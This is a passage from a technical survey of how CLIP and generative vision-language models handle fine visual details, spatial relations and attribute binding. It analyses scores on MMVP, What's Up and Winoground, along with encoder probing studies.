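| Positional and relational context | Where things are relative to each other | 18.7 | 52.3 |
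| Colour and appearance | What colour something is | 57.3 | 75.3 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | An object's physical features | 30.0 | 69.1 |
| Text | Words or symbols in the picture | 14.7 | 67.0 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the camera was | 34.7 | 58.0 |

Tong and colleagues concluded that bigger networks and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state. The largest model, a version of EVA02 with 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3, below a version of SigLIP with 0.9 billion (37.8) and DFN with 1 billion (39.3). Larger input images raised the score of one of three models by a single pair and lowered the scores of the other two.

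It is less certain that the other seven patterns resist scaling, because each pattern has only 15 pairs and the scores are noisy. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single-run pattern scores individually. Viewpoint may be a third pattern that improves with newer models. OpenAI's smaller-image CLIP got 2 of the 15 viewpoint pairs right, while SigLIP and the smaller-image DFN got 8.

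### Scores in 2024

Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above the 25% chance level on MMVP. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% (37 pairs), almost exactly chance, and the original LLaVA scored about 5.5%.

A score that low means LLaVA usually gave the same answer for both images. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, report that LLaVA-1.5-7B got 54.67% of the questions right but only 18.67% of the pairs. The right answers in a pair are opposite, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer twice. These scores imply that LLaVA did this on 108 of the 150 pairs. Of the other 42 pairs, it got both answers right on 28 and both wrong on 14. It therefore had some ability to see the differences, but it missed most of them.

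Four volunteers answered 95.7% of single questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get about 92% of the pairs right (0.957² = 0.916). The actual figure must lie between 91.4% and 95.7%, depending on how often they missed both questions in a pair. Scoring people by pairs makes little difference compared with GPT-4V's gap of more than 50 points, but it matters more for recent models.

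Tong and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4V's errors came from the format of the questions. The model scored 38.7 originally, 40.3 when they swapped the order of the options, and 37.3 when they labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. They took this as evidence that the errors come from the model's vision and not from its language model. The test rules out a simple habit of picking option (a), but it cannot rule out every language bias, because a language model that tends to say "open" about butterfly wings would do so wherever that option appears.

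### Is CLIP the bottleneck?

Most open generative models at the time processed images with CLIP's image network. Tong and colleagues proposed that CLIP is a bottleneck, since a language model cannot answer a question about a detail that the image network did not encode.

Their main evidence is that the generative models tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP. Across the nine patterns, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP. But it was also 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, closed Google models whose image networks were not public. The correlation for GPT-4V was 0.31.

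Some patterns may be harder for any model, which would produce the same correlations even if the models did not inherit CLIP's faults. With only nine data points, a correlation of 0.71 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The two columns of the table above have a correlation of only 0.28, so the link looks weak for the newer generative models, although the two teams may have sorted some questions differently.

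The result also comes partly from how the researchers selected the pairs. They kept only pairs of images that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14 embeds almost identically, a selection *un2CLIP* (2025) calls adversarial. LLaVA uses the same kind of network, so the test consists of cases where its image network was already known to do badly. Of the ten models tested on MMVP-VLM, the two from OpenAI also had the lowest averages, at 19.3 and 20.0. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because CLIP-type models from other groups did little better, including MetaCLIP ViT-L-14 at 23.7 and EVA01 at 23.0. But MMVP doesn't measure how often CLIP-based models fail on ordinary pictures.

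### Adding DINOv2

If CLIP is the bottleneck, a better image network should help. Tong and colleagues tested two ways of adding DINOv2 to LLaVA, which they call Mixture of Features.

The additive version takes a weighted average of the CLIP and DINOv2 features and passes it to the language model. More DINOv2 raised the MMVP score up to a point but made LLaVA worse at following instructions:

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Instruction following |
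|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

The interleaved version keeps the two sets of features separate and alternates them by position in the image. It raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5 to 16.7, and instruction following rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.8. With LLaVA-1.5, it raised MMVP from 24.7 to 31.3 at the same image size, but doubled the number of image tokens (the pieces of visual input the language model processes). Results on other tests were mixed. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, fell from 61.3 to 58.7, while the score on POPE, a test for imagined objects, rose from 85.9 to 86.7.

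These gains support the bottleneck hypothesis only modestly. All the scores in the table are below chance, so much of the improvement could come from LLaVA less often giving the same answer for both images in a pair, even if it is no better at choosing the right answer for each. Even LLaVA-1.5's 31.3 is within the range that guessing could produce on 150 pairs.

The language model matters too. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) lists MMVP scores of 23.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 32.0 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same CLIP network but a larger language model. Training on comparisons also helps. *Img-Diff* (2024) trained small generative models on pairs of images that differ in one replaced object, and LLaVA-1.5-7B then scored higher than the 13B version. Li and colleagues found that generative models can perceive more than CLIP does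 with the same image network, which also suggests that the network is not the only obstacle.

### Attempts to repair CLIP

Other researchers have tried to improve CLIP itself and tested the results on MMVP-VLM. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP to match DINOv2 more closely, which raised the scores of three versions of CLIP by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four pairs.

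*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) used edited images and long captions to raise CLIP ViT-L/14's score from 18.5 to 30.4. Several other methods, including DIVA, GenHancer and un²CLIP, use feedback from an image generator to make CLIP keep more detail. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) combines this kind of feedback with further training to tell images apart. It raised the score of GenHancer's version of OpenAI's CLIP from 25.2 to 26.7, and that of its version of MetaCLIP from 28.2 to 31.8.

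The MetaCLIP result is the best of these, but guessing could score as high as 32.3 on 135 pairs, and unmodified SigLIP already scored 37.8 in 2024. The repairs seem to remove some of CLIP's blind spots, and the rise of 16 pairs in *VITRIX-CLIPIN* is unlikely to be noise. They have not yet produced a version of CLIP that detects these details reliably.

### One name, several scores

Papers often call MMVP-VLM "MMVP", which makes scores easy to confuse. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* reports 30.4 on "MMVP" for CLIP, which matched descriptions to images. Nam and Jeong report 30.6 on MMVP for LLaVA-1.5-7B after their training, but that model answered questions.

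Papers also score MMVP-VLM in different ways. Zhu and colleagues use the group score instead of pair accuracy. Because the two have different chance levels, SigLIP-B16's 22.96 is slightly above chance as a group score but would be slightly below chance as a pair accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues compare GPT-4.1's group score of 68.15 on MMVP-VLM with an earlier record of 70.7, which a system built on GPT-4o set on MMVP. They note in a footnote that these are different tests. Corrected for chance, the scores are 61.8 and 60.9 respectively, so the two systems did about equally well, as far as scores on different tests can be compared.

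Pair accuracy can mean choosing the right image for each description or the right description for each image. Chance is 25% either way, but CLIP should do worse on the second, as it did on Winoground's series items, because the two images have nearly the same vector. In an example from *CLIP-MoE* (2024), CLIP matched two pictures of an alarm clock to the same statement, "hour hand points at 10".

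### Perception more than composition

Zhu and colleagues treat MMVP-VLM as a test of compositional reasoning, while Nguyen and colleagues group MMVP with tests of "vision-centric perception". The second label fits better, because a model asked whether a match flame is round or thin has to see the flame clearly but doesn't have to work out how several words combine.

The two descriptions in an MMVP-VLM pair also use different words. A bag-of-words model could tell "animal inside the basket" from "animal outside the basket" if it recognised what "inside" and "outside" look like. Recognising individual words is not enough on Winoground, where both captions contain the same words.

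The pattern closest to composition is positional and relational context, which covers 15 of the 135 pairs in MMVP-VLM and 16 of the 150 in Basappa and colleagues' sorting of MMVP. The generative models scored lowest on this pattern, at 52.3, but their scores on counting, orientation and viewpoint were all within six points of that. A model's overall MMVP score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can compose meaning.

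### Scores in 2026

Generative models have improved a great deal on MMVP since 2024. Basappa and colleagues give the nine patterns equal weight in their averages, although the patterns contain between 7 and 35 pairs each. The table shows their results recalculated so that every question and every pair counts once.

| Model | Single questions | Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.7 | 91.4–95.7 (implied) | *Eyes Wide Shut?* |
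| Llama 3.2 90B | 92.3 | 85.3 | Basappa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 87.7 | 77.3 | Park, Jung and Kang |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.7 | 77.3 | Basappa and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 71.3 | Basappa and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 70.0 | Basappa and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.7 | 69.3 | Basappa and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 47.3 | Park, Jung and Kang |
| Grok 4 | 64.0 | 44.0 | Basappa and colleagues |
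| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.0 | 41.3 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7 | 18.7 | Nguyen and colleagues |

Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, now scores slightly higher than GPT-4V did in 2023. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 score within three pairs of each other, so the test cannot rank them. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the best current score is probably higher.

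Oddly, Llama 3.2 90B, a model from 2024, beat GPT-5 and every other model in the table. The dataset was already public when Meta released Llama 3.2, so the model may have learned some of the answers, but neither study tested for this. Basappa and colleagues also used GPT-4 to grade the answers, which could have introduced errors.

MMVP scores can shift by several points depending on how the test is set up. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 23.3 in Nam and Jeong's tests but 18.7 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a difference of seven pairs. Park, Jung and Kang report only 20.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, less than half the score of the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But in the same study it scored 78.5 on V\*, a test of details in high-resolution images, where GPT-5 scored 73.3. Its low MMVP score may therefore have more to do with how the researchers ran the test or interpreted its answers than with its visual ability.

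## Is the needed information missing from the model, or present and unused?

Information about where objects are and which colour belongs to which object is mostly present in CLIP's image encoder, but CLIP's score barely uses it. Generative models built on the same frozen encoder get 93% of left/right pairs correct, while CLIP gets 2%. The text side is weaker, because CLIP's caption vector loses about half of the signal about spatial relations. Generative models share other failures with CLIP, such as doing worse as captions mention more things.

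### Four places to look

| Where the failure could lie | What would go wrong | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | The encoder's output does not record the relation | Every model built on that encoder fails too |
| Text encoder | The caption's vector does not record who does what to whom | Nobody can rebuild the caption from its vector, and a better text encoder helps |
| Comparison of the two | Both sides record the relation, but in ways that cosine similarity cannot match up | Tests on each side alone succeed, and a small change to the comparison repairs the score |
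| Training objective | Training hardly ever rewards getting the relation right | More data of the same kind does not help, but training on hard negatives does |

These explanations are compatible, and a poor objective could cause the other three problems.

### One image encoder in two kinds of model

The best evidence about the image encoder comes from What's Up, a test of spatial relations. Kamath, Hessel and Chang built it for *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), using a tripod to photograph household objects and moving only the objects between shots. Each of the 205 sets has four photographs of the same two objects, with captions that differ only in the preposition. In subset A, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In subset B, both objects stand on a black table, and one is left of, right of, in front of or behind the other. Every position occurs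 equally often, so knowing that mugs usually sit on tables doesn't help. Guessing gives 25%. The best of 18 models got 47.8% and CLIP ViT-B/32 got 31.0%, while experts got all of a 100-item sample right.

Li and colleagues used these photographs to compare CLIP ViT-L/14 with three generative models, including LLaVA-1.5, that use the same image encoder with its weights unchanged. They split each set into pairs with opposite relations and scored the generative models with VQAScore. A model passes a pair if it picks the right caption for both photographs, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs.

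| Relation | CLIP, single choices | CLIP, pairs | LLaVA-1.5, single choices | LLaVA-1.5, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, subset A | 49.0 | 1.9 | 96.6 | 93.2 |
| Left/right, subset B | 54.9 | 10.8 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| On/under, subset A | 61.7 | 23.3 | 76.2 | 52.4 |
| Front/behind, subset B | 51.5 | 7.8 | 76.0 | 52.9 |

LLaVA gets its view of the photograph only through CLIP's encoder, so the encoder's output must contain left and right.

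LLaVA's successes are evidence that the encoder kept the needed information, but its failures don't show that the information was lost, because LLaVA may have missed it. This matters for Winoground, where the gains are much smaller. Pair accuracy, which is the same as the text score, was 27.8% for CLIP, 35.8% for Phi-3-V, 39.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and 46.3% for LLaMA-3-V. CLIP's score is compatible with guessing and the other three are not, so the encoder's output also contains some of the information Winoground tests. But LLaMA-3-V still failed more than half the items, and these results don't show why.

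### What LLaVA has that CLIP lacks

CLIP and LLaVA differ in training data, language model, scoring method and the part of the encoder's output they use. Li and colleagues changed these one or two at a time. The table shows the left/right results for subset A.

| Model | Single choices | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP, further trained on LLaVA's data | 50.5 | 1.9 |
| The same, with hard negatives | 50.5 | 1.0 |
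| CLIP with patch vectors, trained on LLaVA's data | 47.6 | 9.7 |
| The same, with position codes | 54.9 | 22.3 |
| The same, with position codes and a stronger text encoder | 50.5 | 10.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by Li and colleagues | 84.5 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the summary vector | 44.2 | 8.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 converted to cosine scoring, question in the prompt | 97.1 | 95.1 |
| The same, without the question | 49.5 | 0.0 |

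Training data does not explain the difference. LLaVA learned left and right from data that did not help CLIP, even when CLIP's training included captions with "left" and "right" swapped as wrong answers. Only about 1% of the examples mention left or right in the phrases Li and colleagues searched for, so CLIP had few relevant examples, but they were enough for LLaVA. SigLIP trained with the swapped captions got exactly 50.0% of single choices right and no pairs, so it must have picked the same caption for both photographs every time.

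A model's accuracy can depend heavily on which part of the encoder's output it uses. CLIP's encoder divides the picture into 576 patches and produces a vector for each, plus one summary vector for the whole picture. CLIP scores captions against the summary vector alone, while LLaVA reads the patch vectors. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA with only the summary vector, its pair accuracy fell from 68.9 to 8.7. Information about left and right seems to be present in the patch vectors but missing from the summary vector, or at least not there in a form that LLaVA's training could extract.

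Giving CLIP the patch vectors didn't solve the problem. The best version, with position codes, got 22.3% of pairs right, which is still below chance. At test time it averaged the patch vectors into one, which discards much of what made them useful. A text encoder made from the language model Llama 3 didn't help either. CLIP's own text encoder could still be a bottleneck, because removing one of two bottlenecks may change nothing.

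The last two rows show results from Li and colleagues, who turned LLaVA into something like a dual encoder, scored by cosine similarity. It got 95.1% of the left/right pairs right, so neither cosine similarity nor contrastive training prevents a model from capturing spatial relations. But the model had to read a question such as "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the table?" before it produced the image vector. Without the question, it got no pairs right.

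The converted LLaVA therefore beats CLIP by computing a new vector of the photograph for each question, which takes more computation than reusing one vector for any caption, as CLIP can. Its advantage was also uneven. On front/behind it got 22.5% of pairs right, better than CLIP's 7.8% but no better than guessing, even though Li and colleagues had chosen the question wording that worked best.

### Finding the objects in CLIP's patches

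A newer experiment gets left and right out of CLIP without any training. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, replace CLIP's score with a rule about positions:

1. Compare the vector for each content word in the caption with the vector for each patch.
2. Use the similarities as weights to compute the average position of each object.
3. Subtract one position from the other along the axis that the caption names.

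Suppose the mug's average position is 0.3 of the way across the picture and the plate's is 0.7. The caption "the mug is left of the plate" then scores 0.4, and the caption with the nouns swapped scores −0.4.

The table gives results for CLIP. The last column is for the same test with each photograph replaced by an unrelated one, which shows the result the captions alone would produce.

| Test | Chance | CLIP's own score | Position rule | Position rule, wrong photograph |
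|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome, left/right | 50 | 49.6 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
| COCO-spatial | 50 | 45.3 | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| What's Up, subset B | 50 | 53.7 | 93.2 | 52.3 |
| VSR, horizontal relations | 50 | 53.9 | 73.9 | 47.8 |
| What's Up, subset A | 25 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 25.7 |

This is strong evidence that CLIP's patches record where things are, but weaker evidence that CLIP represents "left of". The rule takes the coordinates from the patch grid, and a parser determines which noun is the subject and which direction "left" means. CLIP only has to recognise a mug in some patches and a plate in others. The rule also encodes each word separately, which bypasses the text encoder's handling of word order.

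*Readout Blindness* proves that a score that matches words to patches can still fail if it uses only symmetric facts about the patches, such as how far apart they are. The distance from the mug to the plate equals the distance from the plate to the mug, so the right caption ties with the version that swaps the nouns. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's cosine score. Swapping the nouns changes CLIP's caption vectors, and the scores don't tie, but they favour the right caption only about half the time.

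### What the caption vector keeps

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested the text encoder without any images. They trained a language model, T5, to rebuild a caption from the encoder's vector for it, then tested T5 on 18,100 new captions such as "a crab lifting a rhino". They reasoned that if a decoder with that much training can't recover a relation from the vector, CLIP probably can't use it.

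The decoder rebuilt 13.2% of the captions exactly from the vectors of CLIP ViT-B/32 and 28.5% from those of ViT-L/14. It rebuilt 92.9% from an encoder trained for this purpose, so a single vector can hold enough information to rebuild most captions. Exact matching is strict, and the decoder sometimes added details, such as a hand holding the tarantula in one caption. But the results fit the text explanation, because with ViT-L/14 the decoder recovered 81.8% of captions like "an orange cat", 37.2% like "a cat chasing a dog" and 17.8% like "a cat to the left of a dog".

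Kamath and colleagues then checked whether these losses predict mistakes with images. They wrote captions for 600 pairs of photographs, and the two captions in each pair differed by one word. ViT-L/14 failed the text score on 83% of items where the decoder got at least one caption wrong, and on 47% of items where the decoder got both right. They conclude that keeping the relation in the text vector is necessary but not sufficient. The failures in the second group must come from the image encoder or from the comparison of image and text vectors. The link between decoder errors and model failures could also be partly indirect, since relations that are hard to put into a caption vector may be hard to see as well.

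*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) estimates that, for one-sentence captions, 98% of the colour signal in the words reaches CLIP's final text vector, compared with 52% of the signal for spatial relations. Widening the text encoder from 512 to 768 dimensions did not help with spatial relations. Kamath and colleagues had similarly found that moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised recovery by 20.7 points on captions without spatial relations and by only 4 on captions with them.

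Diwan and colleagues' paraphrase probes left it unclear whether CLIP's text encoder captures the needed information, because the two versions of their paper disagree. These later results suggest that whether it does depends on what the caption describes.

### Colours in both vectors that do not line up

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* attributes the problem to the comparison between image and text. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. For each object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict its colour from CLIP's image vector. No combination of object and colour in the test appeared in training.

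| Scenes | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector | CLIP matching image to caption | After a linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

The matching columns have a chance level of 50%, so CLIP was close to guessing even though each of its vectors contained the answer. The adjustment, LABCLIP, multiplies the text vector by one learned matrix and leaves both encoders frozen. The researchers compared the directions that the image probes and the text probes use for the same colour and object. The cosine similarity of the two directions was 0.09 to 0.20 before the adjustment and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

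The paper compares the probes on CLEVR with a chance level of 12%, for eight colours, which makes their results look stronger than they are. If a model's vectors encode both colours in a scene but not which object has which, a probe can still guess right half the time. The researchers trained a bag-of-words version of CLIP, and probes on its vectors got 66% for images and 85% for text. Compared with those figures, the 96% for images is still convincing, but the 100% for text is a smaller improvement than the 12% baseline suggests.

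The image probes' accuracy also fell in crowded scenes, from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. The matrix was trained on captions with swapped colours, so it has to be retrained for other material. That may be why it did little on ColorSwap.

Two 2026 papers support the idea that colours get lost when several objects are combined into one vector. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* found that CLIP's text vector for a single object, such as "large red rubber sphere", is very informative, but that merging several such vectors into one query is unreliable. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* matched segments of the caption to parts of the image instead of comparing whole vectors. This raised CLIP's group score on colour swaps from 2.0 to 75.6 on the development set. It did not solve swaps of size, material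 and quantity, where the best scores were 7.2, 12.9 and 4.7, all below the chance level of 16.7.

### What the training objective rewards

CLIP's training does little to reward learning spatial relations. In the What's Up study, Kamath and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. Only 0.2% contained common spatial prepositions, and many of those were ambiguous. A training batch will often contain several breeds of dog but hardly ever the same dog both on and under the same table, so learning breeds helps CLIP match images to captions more than learning positions does.

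Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts a number on this, using a simplified loss that compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time. Consider a bag-of-words scorer. If the wrong caption has different words, it does nearly as well as a perfect scorer. If the wrong caption has the same words, the two tie, and a tie costs log 2, or about 0.69. The most that training can gain by learning to combine words is therefore

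(share of wrong captions with the same words) × log 2,

plus a term that becomes tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one wrong caption in a million has the same words, the gain is less than a millionth. Getting every combination backwards costs almost nothing either. The result holds for any way of computing the score, so an encoder with more capacity would have no more incentive.

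Lo also shows that no general theorem rules out a single vector recording which attribute goes with which object. The limits he proves depend on extra conditions. One family of encoders builds a caption's vector by repeatedly merging the vectors of its parts. For these encoders, the difference between a caption and its swapped version shrinks as 2/bᴰ, where b is the number of parts merged at each step and D is the depth of nesting. In his simulations with 512 dimensions and b = 2, swaps were detectable only to a depth of two. CLIP does not necessarily work this way. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) found that, given enough data, single-vector models can learn to bind attributes to objects in ways that carry over to new objects.

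Adding swapped captions to training worked for colours, both in LABCLIP and when Burapacheep and colleagues trained CLIP on ColorSwap. It failed for positions, which suggests that the training objective is not the whole problem. Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on 4 million LAION captions that contain prepositions, each with a wrong version that reversed the preposition. The training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the reversed captions. CLIP narrowed the choice to the right caption and its reverse but could not learn which was which, and neither more data nor a larger model changed that.

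The training objective is a good explanation of why CLIP never learned left and right, but it doesn't explain why CLIP still fails to learn them when the objective requires it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the problem lies in the summary vector, which CLIP has to compute without access to the caption.

### Failures that other designs share

Failure on left and right also occurs in models that, unlike dual encoders, don't compute the image vector in advance. In *Readout Blindness*, the matching heads of BLIP, BLIP-2 and FLAVA, which process image and caption together, got between 49.9% and 51.0% of the Visual Genome left/right items right, no better than CLIP. These heads were trained, like CLIP, to match pictures to captions, which supports the view that training matters as much as architecture. Even a generative model can leave information unused. Qwen3.6-27B got 74.8% of the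 same items right when scored by the likelihood of its answers and 89.7% when it answered in chat.

The widest comparison of designs is SCoDA, which Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Where Does Composition Break?* It tests whether a model fails because it can't recognise the parts of a caption or because it recognises them separately but fails when they are combined. They built captions with 2 to 12 parts (objects, attributes and relations) and changed one part at a time, for example "sofa" to "chair". They tested each change both in the full caption and in a short sentence such as "There is a sofa in the image." Recognition is the accuracy on the short sentences. The integration gap is the percentage of that accuracy lost in the full caption, so a model that gets 80% of the short sentences and 76% of the full captions right has a gap of 5%.

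| Model | Type | Recognition (chance 50) | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | dual encoder | 69.5 | 2.28 |
| NegCLIP | dual encoder | 72.8 | 3.02 |
| CE-CLIP | dual encoder | 72.6 | 3.72 |
| CLIC | dual encoder | 70.8 | −0.75 |
| SigLIP 2 | dual encoder | 74.2 | 2.86 |
| BLIP | matching head | 80.7 | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-12B | generative | 86.1 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | generative | 89.8 | 0.18 |

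CE-CLIP, another version of CLIP trained on hard negatives, has the best SugarCrepe score of the CLIP ViT-B/32 variants and the widest gap. The generative models' lead over CLIP comes almost entirely from recognition. They score 17 to 21 points higher on the short sentences, and nearly all the gaps in the table are under 4%.

SCoDA doesn't test word order, though. Its wrong captions contain a different word, so a bag-of-words model that recognised sofas and chairs could pass. A small gap means a detail does not get lost in a long caption, but the model could still fail Winoground.

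More generally, SCoDA finds that every type of model gets worse as captions grow, mainly when the added parts are of the kind being tested. Extra objects make a wrong object harder to spot, and extra attributes make a wrong attribute harder to spot, but adding parts of other kinds has little effect. Generative models do better than dual encoders on captions with many objects, but not on captions with many attributes. In dual encoders, adding parts of the same kind also moves the vectors of the right and wrong captions closer together, which fits Kamath and colleagues' account of the text encoder. That account can't explain why generative models also get worse, because they don't compress the caption into one vector.

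The remaining errors in generative models look more like trouble keeping track of objects than trouble locating them. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, whose image encoders label every patch with its position. When they reversed the left-to-right labels without changing any pixels, the main model from each series gave the answer it gives for a mirrored photograph on 84% to 93% of left/right questions. Some of those changes come from disruption, because shifting the labels by half the picture also flipped most answers. When they instead reversed the positions in the language model, at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the mirrored photograph changed. These models therefore get left and right mainly from the image encoder, as LLaVA must. In most of their remaining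 errors, they gave the same relation whichever of the two objects the question was about, answering, for example, both that the cup was left of the plate and that the plate was left of the cup.

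## How do generative models score now?

Generative models now pass most Winoground items, but the best published results are more than a year old. GPT-4.1 has the highest ordinary group score, 69.75, which Zhu and colleagues measured in September 2025, compared with 85.50 for the crowdworkers. On NaturalBench, a larger test with two photographs and two questions per item, OpenAI's o3 got all four answers right on 55.1% of items in 2025, compared with 92.1% for people.

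Nobody appears to have published a score on either test for GPT-5, GPT-6, Gemini 3 or a Claude model. Researchers do run newer models on newer image tests, such as Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 on *DominoBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from still images.

### Winoground since GPT-4V

The last column of the table corrects for chance, which is 6.25 for models that chose an answer and 16.67 for models scored by probability.

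| Model and prompt | Source | Form of answer | Group score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, plain | *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2023 | choice | 17.3 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4V, plain | same | choice | 33.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4V, scene graph first | same | choice | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4V, plain | Wu and colleagues, 2023 | choice | 39.25 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4V, description first | same | choice | 58.75 | 56.0 |
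| CLIP-FlanT5 | Lin and colleagues, 2024 | probability | 46.0 | 35.2 |
| InternVL-8B | Sinha and colleagues, 2025 | probability | 51.25 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | probability | 69.75 | 63.7 |
| Crowdworkers | Thrush and colleagues, 2022 | share answering "yes" | 85.5 | 82.6 |

After correction, CLIP-FlanT5, the open model that Lin and colleagues used for VQAScore, scores 35.2, the same as plain GPT-4V. Without the correction, it seems to beat GPT-4V by about seven points in the version tested by Wu and colleagues.

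Two teams tested GPT-4V with a plain prompt in 2023, and their results differ by 23 items. A five-point gap between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one prompt or model is better.

In 2026, *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* reported a score of 66.0 for an open model. After correction, that score is 59.2 if the model scored each pair, or 63.7, level with GPT-4.1, if it chose between answers.

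The group scores in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting* appear to be ordinary Winoground group scores, although the paper describes them as averages of the text and image scores. GPT-4V's plain group score of 33.5 is lower than both its text score (60.3) and its image score (45.3), so it cannot be their average.

### What the prompts change

A plain prompt gives the model the images, the options and an instruction to answer. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4V describe the image first, so that it could use its own description when it chose. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting* asks for something more structured, in two steps:

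1. The model receives the image, the question and an instruction to write a scene graph (objects, attributes and relations) in JSON, a structured text format.
2. The model receives the image again with its scene graph and the question, and replies with the letter of an option.

The paper compares this with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before answering but does not prescribe a format. The table gives Winoground group scores.

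| Model | Plain | Ordinary chain of thought | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Sphinx | 16.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 33.5 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

Most of GPT-4V's gain came from ordinary chain of thought, which added 7.5 points. The scene graph added only 2.3 more, or about nine items. The improvement was larger when GPT-4V chose between images (9.2 points on the image score) than when it chose between captions (3.7 points).

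With a scene graph, InstructBLIP's text score (26.0) and image score (27.0) are what guessing would produce, but its group score (11.5) is above the range for guessing. This could happen if the model answers everything correctly on a few easy items and repeats one answer on many of the others.

Describing the image first probably helps because the model then only has to compare its description, such as "the mug is in the grass", with two captions, and language models are good at comparing sentences. The prompt cannot correct a relation that the model misread in the photograph, so Wu and colleagues' 58.75 suggests that GPT-4V could often extract the right relation from the image but did not use it when it answered immediately.

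### Small models that score pairs

Small, non-generative models can beat chance on Winoground. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) trained two such models to rate how well a caption describes an image. Both work like a matching head. The larger has 674 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as CLIP-FlanT5.

Gomes and colleagues took a version of the BEiT-3 network already trained to answer questions about images and trained it further in two stages. The first stage trained it to tell true captions from false ones. A language model wrote many of the false captions by changing a detail or swapping who does what to whom, and a program made others by shuffling or repeating words. The second stage trained the network to match people's ratings of captions.

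| Scorer | Parameters (billions) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.43 | 30.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| BEiTScore, small | 0.22 | 39.5 | 28.5 | 18.3 |
| BEiTScore, large | 0.67 | 55.5 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| EXPERT | 13.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 28.3 |
| FLEUR | 13.4 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 28.8 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | 11.5 | 60.8 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

FLEUR and EXPERT are caption raters built on large language models. The VQAScore result is within five items of the 46.0 that Lin and colleagues reported, so their score replicates well.

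Gomes and colleagues write that both versions of BEiTScore consistently exceed chance on Winoground. The large version clearly does, but the small version's image and group scores are within the range expected from guessing, and only its text score is convincingly above chance.

The first stage of training raised the large version's group score from 27.0 to 34.5, a gain of 30 items. A learned preference for ordinary English would not help on Winoground, so the gain probably reflects better matching of captions to images. The same stage barely changed how well the large version agreed with people's ratings.

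Agreement with human ratings is a poor guide to how well a model composes meaning. EXPERT matched human ratings more closely than VQAScore did on all six sets, but its Winoground group score was 16.5 points lower.

### How NaturalBench works

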